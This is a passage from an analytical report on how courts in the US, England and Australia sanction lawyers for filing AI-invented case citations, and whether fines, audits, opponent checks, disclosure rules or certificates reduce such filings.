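Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities, but didn't fine them. She gave them ten days to send a copy of her order to their client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they were handling, and to every lawyer in their firm. Butler Snow asked her to consider that real cases supported the same legal points. She refused, because reducing the sanctions for lawyers who happened to be right would tempt any lawyer who already felt sure of the law to skip checking the citations. She also refused to reduce the sanctions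 because of embarrassing press coverage, which Castel had taken into account.

Losing trust made checking much more expensive for Butler Snow. The firm paid for 28 lawyers from another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings, and they found no other invented citations. At the six minutes per citation and $300 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost $72,000. Checking the five false citations before filing would have cost $150.

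### Evasion and defiance on appeal

Heather Hersh's brief in a credit-reporting case contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, so checking that the cases existed would not have exposed them. When the Fifth Circuit asked whether and how she had verified the brief, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The court checked the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. She did not admit to using AI until the court asked directly, and then claimed that it had only helped to organise her arguments.

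In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the court fined attorney Hersh $2,500 under Rule 46(c) and its inherent power. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming. The false material hadn't decided the appeal, which the court had resolved in favor of Hersh's side a month earlier, so the fine was for the work she had caused and the answers she gave.

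A month later, the Sixth Circuit imposed a penalty six times as large on each of two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. Their briefs in three appeals arising from a city fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The court had ordered them to provide copies of every case they cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how they had checked the citations. Instead of complying, they said the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassing them.

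Each of the two lawyers had to pay a $15,000 fine. Together they also owed the opponents' legal fees and double costs for all three appeals, and the court sent its order to the chief judge to consider discipline. Judge John Bush explained in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) that Rule 38 covered the fees and costs without any finding about intent, but that the fines relied on the court's inherent power, which required bad faith. He found an improper motive in the lawyers' attempt to win with law that didn't exist, and pointed to their refusal to explain. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. The court didn't need to, because a lawyer must read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

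### The Oregon winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* led to a far larger penalty, about $110,000. Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of the family winery and $12 million. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. When the brothers' lawyers pointed these out, her main lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Clarke described the case as a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume" and wrote that neither the lawyers nor their client had been candid or apologetic enough.

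The judge fined Brigandi $15,500, which matches a rate of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The brothers' costs and fees added $94,704.38, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), by the legal news service Mealey's, bringing the total to about $110,200.

Clarke also dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently. The brothers had said she probably used AI to draft the briefs, and she and Brigandi offered no evidence against that. Rule 11 doesn't let a court fine a represented client for unsupported legal arguments, as the legal software company Vaquill AI notes in its account of the order. Dismissal may have cost her more than any fine. If she had even a 1% chance of winning $12 million, her claim was worth $120,000, more than the two lawyers had to pay combined.

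### Who in the legal team pays

Five Butler Snow lawyers were named on one or both of the Alabama motions. Manasco released two who had done no work on them and gave the other three the same punishment, though only one had used ChatGPT. The other two had assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it. William Cranford had drafted, signed and filed the motions, but checked his supervisor's additions only for typing and grammar. William Lunsford, who led the group, skimmed one motion and didn't read the other. He first responded to the show-cause order by asking to miss the hearing.

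Shared liability gives each lawyer on a filing, including those who didn't know about the AI, a reason to make sure that somebody has checked the citations. It doesn't require three lawyers to check the same five citations, which would triple the work. Manasco criticized Lunsford partly because he neither verified the citations nor asked anyone else to. Butler Snow responded with a new rule that someone must confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every citation before a filing goes out.

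The firm was not sanctioned, partly because Manasco acted under the court's inherent power rather than Rule 11. Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, which is why the *Mata* firm owed part of the $5,000. Under inherent power, Manasco looked for bad faith in the firm's own conduct and found reasonable policies, an apology and an expensive investigation. Other firms can't count on that result. In *Rivera v. Triad* (2026), a judge in the same Alabama court reprimanded both the lawyer and his firm and suspended the lawyer from practising there for three months, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

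Local counsel's responsibility is harder to judge. A lawyer from another state usually must work with a locally licensed one to appear in federal court, and the local lawyer often does little beyond filing papers. Tim Murphy, local counsel in the winery case, told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. He also argued that he hadn't known the local rules required him to review them, according to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*. Clarke found that Murphy had wilfully failed to participate meaningfully, despite a warning, and ordered him to pay 15% of the brothers' costs and fees, about $14,200.

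A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that all three lawyers behind a brief with AI-generated authorities had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

Neither local lawyer had much to do with writing the briefs. Murphy denied that checking the citations was his job, while the Delaware lawyer accepted that it was, so the different results reward taking responsibility, which courts want to encourage. But late delivery is a poor excuse for skipping a lookup that takes minutes. If courts accept it too readily, out-of-state lawyers can avoid the local lawyer's check by sending every brief an hour before the deadline. The finding of a breach at least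 gives the Delaware lawyer a reason to check next time.

### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter

Candour has the clearest effect on the punishment. The Fifth Circuit has held that a warning may be enough for a first, unintentional offence if the lawyer has already admitted it and apologised. Hoodline's *Oregon Supreme Court Slams Lawyers Over AI Phantom Cases* (2026) reports that in one June 2026 matter, the court accepted a $500 sanction and allowed a limited refiling. In another matter that month, the filers admitted that a service called LegalAI had invented their citations, then filed another document with more inventions less than 12 hours later. The court dismissed the whole proceeding, according to an announcement by the State of Oregon.

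A good practical reason to reward candour is that it saves recipients work. The Fifth Circuit searched several databases because Hersh wouldn't explain her quotations, and the Sixth Circuit had to verify every citation Irion and Egli had made. An early confession would have spared both courts most of that work. But the reward should have a limit. If a prompt apology cancels the whole penalty, a filer can skip the check and apologise only if someone notices. Manasco limited the reward in *Johnson v. Dunn*, counting the lawyers' remorse as a reason not to suspend them but still removing them from the case.

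Repeated misconduct counts against a lawyer, especially after a warning. A Texas judge had found Hersh reckless in June 2025 but did not fine her. Irion and Egli were appealing sanctions orders when they filed their fake citations, and both had been disciplined before for lack of candour. Bush cited both facts as reasons for severity, along with their defiance of the show-cause order and the contempt they showed for the court in answering it. He said he chose $15,000 partly because the misconduct ran through three cases.

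Butler Snow's policy was the firm's best defence and also the strongest evidence against Reeves, the lawyer who ignored it. This gives firms a reason to write clear rules, but a policy that nobody enforces could protect a firm without preventing fake citations. Manasco looked beyond the written policy and gave weight to the wide search for other fakes.

Some penalties add to the client's harm, which is a reason against imposing them. Courts generally spare clients who didn't know about the invented citations, as they did the Alabama commissioner and the plaintiff in *Whiting*. But removing a lawyer can still leave the client without one. Manasco found no hardship because the state attorney general had other lawyers ready to take over, and she paused the case for 30 days. A client whose only lawyer works for a share of the winnings might not find another, so the same order could end a good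 claim.

Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, criticise the trend towards severity on different grounds. They stress the difference between reckless misconduct and honest mistakes, and ask whether harsh sanctions are proportionate when fake citations typically do minimal harm to the outcome. They seem right about outcomes when somebody catches the citation in time. But the hours spent catching it also harm the opponent, whether or not the lawyer meant well. An honest mistake is a good reason to let the lawyer keep their licence, but a weaker reason to make the opponent pay for those hours.

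### England and Australia

English courts can penalise careless lawyers more directly. They may order a lawyer to pay "wasted costs" for improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, so a judge can make the lawyer compensate the opponent without finding bad faith. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), lawyers bringing a homeless man's claim against a London council cited five cases that didn't exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre representing him dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

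The High Court then considered the case together with a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank. In the bank case, 18 of the 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI tools, whereas clients normally rely on their solicitors. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

In *Ayinde*, the court said its possible responses ranged from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and it was unclear who had supervised her. It warned other lawyers not to treat this decision as a precedent. It expected to refer lawyers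 to their regulator in most cases and thought criticism alone was unlikely to be enough.

Later in 2025, an immigration tribunal applied this approach to a barrister who had relied on a non-existent Court of Appeal decision and then tried to defend it at the hearing. The tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, but did not start contempt proceedings because he had not known the case was false when he cited it.

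Australian judges also combine modest sums with referrals to regulators, who can restrict a lawyer's right to practise. In 2024 a Melbourne solicitor gave a family court a list of authorities that legal software had invented. Although he apologised and paid the other side's costs for the wasted hearing, the judge referred him to the state regulator. In 2025 the regulator took away his right to run his own practice or handle clients' money, and put him under supervision for two years. The same year a federal judge ordered a lawyer in an immigration case, *JNE24*, to pay A$8,371 in costs personally and referred him to the regulator in Western Australia. He had used one AI system to draft his submissions and another to check them, but neither caught the fake cases.

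### Are the fines too small to matter?

Before *Johnson v. Dunn*, US courts mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000. In the earlier example, checking saved the filer money only if the penalty was at least about $2,780 with a 90% chance of detection, or $25,000 with a 10% chance. The second figure is more than either lawyer was fined in *Whiting*. Many fines are therefore too low to make a purely self-interested lawyer check. They have also become predictable. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer who hadn't fully verified his citations proposed a $1,000 penalty for himself, citing his remorse, his prompt correction and his lack of intent to deceive.

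Manasco argued that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite", and Bush made a similar point about small fines. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because published orders record the lawyers whom fines failed to deter and leave out those who read about *Mata* and started checking. The number of orders can also rise simply because more lawyers use AI.

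The usual reply is that lawyers fear for their reputation and licence far more than they fear a fine. At $300 an hour, a lawyer earns back Hersh's $2,500 fine in little more than a day, while the Melbourne solicitor could not practise independently for at least two years. But referring a lawyer to a regulator has drawbacks as a deterrent, because the regulator may take a year to act or may do nothing.

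Publicity is an even less certain punishment, because clients may not care. At the hearing in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a representative of the Alabama attorney general said that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice". That was one of Manasco's reasons for removing the lawyers herself. Disqualification immediately takes away a lawyer's remaining work on the case, whatever the client thinks.

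Publicity also helps recipients know whose filings to check. Bush wrote that his court must now independently verify everything Irion and Egli write. That is a lot of work for the court, but it will almost certainly catch their next fabrication, so even a modest fine can deter them. These penalties do little to deter a lawyer who is sure that the citations are real. Reeves already had his firm's warnings, its written policy and access to Westlaw, and he still didn't look up five cases.

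## Have sanctions reduced fabricated filings, and who does the checking now?

Nobody has shown that sanctions have reduced fabricated filings. Court decisions about such filings multiplied in 2025 and have probably become less frequent during 2026, but better AI models could explain the fall as easily as fear of punishment. When filers don't check their own filings, opponents and judges still do the checking, and courts reimburse opponents for only some of that work.

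### What the Charlotin database counts

Most figures on this subject come from one database, AI Hallucination Cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether invented citations were a real problem. He compiles it using referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

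A decision qualifies for the list if it finds or implies that a party relied on material an AI system invented. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. The list therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. It also includes many decisions that imposed no punishment. In a copy from January 2026, 21 of the 50 most recent entries ended in a warning.

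The list held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Robert gives 2,334 as of November 23.

Vaquill (2026) downloaded the records in October and counted 4 US decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point. Another 885 decisions, about 59% of the US total, involved people representing themselves.

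The worldwide count of decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23. Late additions will probably shrink this decline. In May, Charlotin put the pace at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, and the first-quarter count has since grown to 462. But late additions may not explain the whole decline, because the fourth quarter was already more than half over and had less than a third of the third quarter's total.

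Britain shows no such fall. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, published on September 3, 2026, and 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, published on October 28, though some of the rulings may be older.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". US federal courts alone receive roughly 200,000 civil suits a year from people who aren't prisoners, and a single suit can produce dozens of briefs. By comparison, 587 decisions about lawyers in nearly four years is a tiny number. Either fabrications are rare or most of them go unnoticed, and we can't determine which from a list of those that were noticed.

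### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) describes the lawyers in the database. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, took the US entries involving lawyers or paralegals from June 2023 to early October 2025 and removed a duplicate and two mislabelled entries, which left 114 cases. She read the court orders to find out which side had filed the suspect material and which firm the lawyers worked for, then looked up each firm's size, often on its website.

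Some cases involved several firms, which brought the total to 129 firms. Half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only 11 were larger. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%, while the rest didn't fit either group. An AI tool was named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them and Westlaw's AI products in six, so paying for a specialist tool didn't always prevent the problem.

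The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether small firms are more careless. Most American law firms are small, so most firms on any list of offenders would be small even if size made no difference. The relevant comparison is fabrications per AI-assisted filing, and nobody has that number for firms of any size. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before a judge has to write about them. Similarly, ChatGPT may lead simply because it is the tool most lawyers use.

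Pfefferkorn acknowledges smaller weaknesses. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, and in some orders the court only suspected AI use. Still, the pattern fits the differences in how easily lawyers can check citations. A lawyer at a large firm can usually open any case in seconds, which Schwartz couldn't do in *Mata*.

### Why the count can rise while lawyers become more careful

Manasco and Bush both inferred from the flow of new cases that small penalties don't work. But the number of decisions depends on five things multiplied together:

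decisions = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those containing a fabrication × chance that somebody finds it × chance that a judge writes about it.

Sanctions are supposed to reduce the third. The table uses invented numbers to show how little the total can say about it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those containing a fabrication | 4% | 2% |
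| Filings containing a fabrication | 400 | 600 |
| Chance that somebody finds it | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a judge then writes about it | 50% | 75% |
| Decisions | 20 | 135 |

Decisions rise almost sevenfold, although people who use AI have become twice as careful. Courts are still worse off in the second year because they receive 600 bad filings, up from 400 in the first.

AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share with such signs rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. The estimate is rough because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. To address this, the researchers calibrated their estimate using filings known to contain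 AI fabrications and filings written before ChatGPT.

More people are also suing without a lawyer, and they are the people least able to check a citation. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of non-prisoner cases rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

Decisions about American lawyers increased fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Growing use of AI probably can't explain the whole increase, because people also started looking for invented cases. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that there were very few cases before April 2025, the month he began his list, and that they then appeared daily. Judges who have read about *Mata* know what an invented case looks like, and a judge who once ignored a bad citation may now write a paragraph about it. Nobody has measured how much either change contributed.

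#### Better models or fear of sanctions?

Charlotin credits the decline in 2026 mainly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the best direct test covers only older models and gives mixed results. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive versions of free ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

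If errors were independent, those last two rates would give a brief with twenty citations a 22% and a 74% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. So changes in the free models may have pushed the count up until late 2025. If 2026 models produce fewer fabricated citations, the count could fall even if lawyers are no more careful.

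The kind of error may be changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to find than a case that doesn't exist, so a falling count might partly mean that recipients are missing more errors.

#### Evidence on deterrence

The penalties may be too small and too rare to deter much. Vaquill found a fine or fee award in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If every payment had been that size, the average cost to a lawyer whose fabrication led to a decision would have been about $800. The self-interested filer in the earlier example would check only if she expected not checking to cost her more than $2,500. Counting fabrications that nobody finds would lower the average further. However, a few very large awards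 raise the true average, and 116 of the entries record a professional sanction.

Some people keep citing invented cases after a direct warning. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another invented case and then, in one justice's words, cited more "at the end of the very next sentence". Such examples show that sanctions fail with some people, but not how often they fail.

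Experiments outside legal practice suggest that warnings and incentives help a little. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked the summaries more often, but not the mathematics. Some said they already trusted AI with numbers, or were short of time. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, cash rewards for correct answers and feedback on each answer made people less likely to accept faulty AI answers, but they still accepted some. Unlike lawyers, none of these participants risked losing a licence. But if lawyers respond in the same way, a warning about invented cases may make them look up case names but still trust the quotations.

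#### What data would settle it

A court system could learn much more by auditing random briefs. Researchers would draw a sample from each year, look up every citation, and have a lawyer confirm each apparent fake. They would need briefs from before ChatGPT as a baseline, because people have always made citation errors. Comparing the confirmed fakes with those the courts had already noticed would show how often recipients miss them.

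If the share of briefs with a fabrication fell from 2% to 1%, researchers would need only about 2,300 briefs from each of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual statistical threshold. Software could do the first search, but a person would need to make the final judgment. When Liu and colleagues tested automated checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of US cases.

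The audit would also need yearly counts of filings and a survey of how many filers used AI. Even then, it couldn't show whether a drop in fabricated filings came from fear of sanctions or from better models. To find out, researchers could compare courts that sharply raised their penalties with similar courts that didn't, using filings from the same months, since lawyers in both would have had the same models available.

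Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a simpler proposal from Oliver Roberts, who wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' central administration. That would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it would still miss the fabrications that courts never find.

### Who finds the fakes, and who gets paid for it

The database does not record who noticed each error, so it can't show what share opposing lawyers catch. Opposing lawyers caught the errors in *Mata* and *Johnson v. Dunn*, while the judges caught them in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025).

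In *Noland*, a California appeal, a lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs. The Court of Appeal discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated (WisBlawg, 2025). It imposed a $10,000 sanction and referred him to the state bar. It also found the appeal frivolous, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the opposing lawyers "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and had apparently learned of them only from the court's order.

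This refusal makes sense for the fakes, since the opponents had done no work to find them. But they had still spent time answering a frivolous appeal. Because they hadn't caught the fakes, the filer kept money he might otherwise have had to pay them.

Opponents who do find the fakes can recover substantial sums. A court in Alabama awarded opposing counsel more than $55,000, and a New York order of October 2026 required a payment of nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the errors. At $300 an hour, those amounts would cover about 180 and 130 hours of legal work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case removed a California lawyer and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 to opposing counsel.

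Most opponents get much less, or nothing. Nearly three-quarters of the US entries involving lawyers record no payment, and some of the recorded payments are fines that go to the court. Fee awards cover only the searches that find a fabrication. A firm that checks every citation in fifty briefs and finds nothing fabricated has to charge its own clients for the time.

### Should opponents have a duty to check?

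*Noland* may have been the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's fake citations, according to LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language towards lawyers who miss such citations.

There is a good case for expecting opposing lawyers to check citations. They have to answer the brief anyway, and they can't easily argue that a precedent doesn't apply without reading it. They know the area of law better than a judge who hears every kind of dispute. They have the strongest motive, because an invented case that nobody catches may lose them the lawsuit. If more of them checked, filers would be more likely to be caught, and a modest penalty would deter more of them. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* warns that a lawyer who misses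 the fakes may lose the chance to recover fees.

Under existing professional rules, lawyers must report serious misconduct that they know about, but they have no duty to investigate every filing by the other side, as UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* points out.

Cost is a bigger objection. Suppose 2% of briefs contain a fabrication and checking one brief by hand costs $600, as in the earlier example. Opponents would spend $30,000 to find each bad brief, five times the $6,000 of harm the example assumed. With a $2 automated search, they would spend $100 for each bad brief, plus the time to follow up the results. So requiring opponents to run a quick search could be worthwhile even if requiring them to read every cited case would not be. The quick search would miss most false quotations, though.

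A duty on opponents to catch invented cases also assumes that they research more carefully than the side that filed them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a federal case in Mississippi, both sides filed invented cases. Many opponents have no lawyer, and it would be unreasonable to make a tenant facing a landlord's attorney lose money for failing to notice that a precedent doesn't exist.

The strongest reason against giving opponents a duty to check is that it could benefit the filer. If courts reduce what the filer owes whenever the opponent misses the fakes, the filer gains from the opponent's mistake. Courts can avoid this by awarding opponents payment for the checking they do and, when they miss the fakes, ordering the filer to pay a similar sum to the court. Opponents would then still have a reason to check, and the filer would gain nothing from their failure.

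### When the judge misses it too

If the opponent doesn't check, the judge is the last person who can stop an invented case from becoming part of a ruling. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted an order that one side's lawyer had drafted and that contained bogus citations. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, thinks it "frighteningly likely" that this will happen again, according to Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Judges with heavy caseloads often ask lawyers to draft orders for them. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges handling more than 100 cases on some mornings. At six minutes per citation, checking just one citation in each of those cases would take a judge more than ten hours.

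Judges' staff can also introduce errors. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told Senator Chuck Grassley that people in their offices had used AI tools on rulings that the judges later withdrew or replaced. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers had pointed out the mistakes, so the parties checked the court's work. More than 60% of federal judges have now used AI at least once, according to Saxena.

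A fake citation does more damage in a ruling than in a brief. The losing party has to obey the order until a court changes it, and may have to pay for an appeal to correct an error that a search could have caught in minutes. Rule 11 gives that party no claim against the judge for the cost. Other lawyers may also find the ruling in a trusted database and repeat its citations. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis has begun putting a notice above decisions that contain unverifiable citations. Lexis can only do this after somebody notices the problem.

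## Should filers have to certify, disclose or attach proof in advance?

Courts can also impose duties on filers at the time of filing, to try to stop invented citations before anyone else has to read them. Judges have tried or considered four such duties, and often combine several in one order. Filers may have to disclose that they used AI, certify that the cited authorities (cases, statutes and other legal sources) are real, supply links or copies, or run the brief through an automatic citation check.

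The table estimates what each duty costs and saves for the twenty-citation brief in the earlier example. It assumes that a reader spends six minutes on each citation, two to find the case and four to read it, and that everyone's time costs $300 an hour.

| Duty | Extra cost to the filer | What each reader saves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | A few minutes, or more if she must mark the passages | Nothing directly, but the reader gets a hint about where to look |
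| Certify the authorities | A few minutes if she has already checked them, $600 if she hasn't | Up to $600, if the reader trusts the signature |
| Supply links | About $100, at a minute per citation | About $200 |
| Pass an automatic check | About $2, plus the time to clear up false alarms | The search for cases that don't exist |

### Disclosing the use of AI

In June 2023, while the *Mata* lawyers awaited sanctions, Judge Michael Baylson of the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania ordered filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. The same month, Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade ordered filers to name the program they had used, identify the passages it had drafted, and certify that using it had not exposed confidential information. Vaden wanted to protect business secrets, and his order didn't require filers to certify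 that their citations were real.

Later rules kept the disclosure duty. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil courts in England and Wales, quotes two American examples. The September 2024 local rules of the Northern District of Texas require a brief prepared with generative AI to "disclose this fact on the first page". A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Baylson's district, goes much further, requiring filers to identify which portions AI generated, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify every citation.

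Disclosure of AI use becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose 4% of AI-drafted briefs contain a fabrication and only 0.2% of other briefs do. If 30% of filers use AI, the average brief has a 1.3% risk, so an honest disclosure triples the judge's estimate and gives her a good reason to check the brief closely. If 90% of filers use AI, the average risk is 3.6%, and a disclosure raises it only to 4%.

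A disclosure rule can also penalise a lawyer who checked every case but forgot the notice, even though someone who disclosed without checking anything would have complied.

The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, rejects a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). The Council expects that it will soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI, because AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software. It also worried that declarations would raise more questions for judges and cause delay, and that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool. The Council also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026).

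The Council took a different view of evidence because a witness's memory, unlike a cited case, can't be looked up. Under its proposals, a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement, so that the evidence stays in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts could use AI for substantive work, but would have to explain that use in enough detail for opponents to test the result. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, which the interim report cites, 20% had already used AI in that role. The proposals don't bind anyone until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules acts on them.

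Stricter rules on evidence are already in force in New South Wales. The Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, reproduced in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), prohibits using generative AI to write or rephrase a witness's evidence, and requires each affidavit to state that it was not used this way. Experts need the court's permission to use generative AI to draft any part of a report, and must normally attach a record of how they used it, such as their prompts.

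### Certifying that authorities are real

The usefulness of a certificate depends on what the filer promises. In May 2023 federal judge Brantley Starr of Dallas ordered lawyers to file one when they first appeared in a case. They had to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft any filing, or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or traditional databases. Lawyers signed before writing most of their briefs, so the certificate couldn't show that they had checked a particular one, and it worked better as a warning that chatbots invent cases.

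In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring a certificate with each filing. Filers would have had to state either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis. After a public consultation that drew many objections, the court decided in June 2024 not to adopt the rule. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for their filings and that using AI would not excuse misconduct.

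Ontario has required a certificate since December 2024, whether or not the lawyer used AI. Whoever signs a factum, the Canadian term for a written argument, certifies that they are "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority" it lists. A case is presumed authentic if it appears on a court's website, on the free database CanLII or with a commercial law publisher, which gives filers an easy and clear way to comply. But the signer is certifying a state of mind, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may honestly have been satisfied.

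Filers in Florida have less room for that defence. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re Amendments* (No. SC2026-0673), added a fourth promise to the three that every signer already made under its Rule 2.515. The signer now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Unlike the older promise that the document has good grounds, this one is not limited to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", so even a careful filer breaks it if a cited case turns out not to exist. A judge may then impose penalties including a reprimand, fees and dismissal, but must first let the signer respond. The change took effect on June 15, 2026, and also covers people without lawyers.

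"Accurately cited" is less clear. It certainly seems to cover a wrong volume or page number, and perhaps an invented quotation, but a judge could reasonably decide that it doesn't cover misstating the case's holding. That uncertainty will matter more as false quotations and misstated law replace invented cases.

The New South Wales note requires more. A lawyer who has used generative AI for written submissions must verify in the submissions that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case, and must do the same for references to the evidence. The original note barred her from using generative AI for this verification. In January 2025 the Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) inserted the word "solely", so AI may now help but can't be the only check. The amended note would have ruled out the method in *JNE24*, the Australian immigration case where a lawyer drafted submissions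 with one AI system and checked them with another.

However, the duty applies only to filers who have used generative AI. The note lists Westlaw Precision as a generative AI program but exempts research software that uses AI to search legal material, so a lawyer must know which kind of feature she used before she can tell whether she has to certify anything. Florida's and Ontario's approach is better, because a fake citation burdens its readers equally whether a chatbot or a lawyer produced it.

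Chief Justice Andrew Bell began reviewing the note in November 2025 and asked lawyers for comments by December 18 (Bell, *Use of Generative AI*, 2025). The state's Local Court adopted the note the following month (Local Court of New South Wales, *Practice Note*, 2026), and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it in May 2026.

### Do existing duties make certificates redundant?

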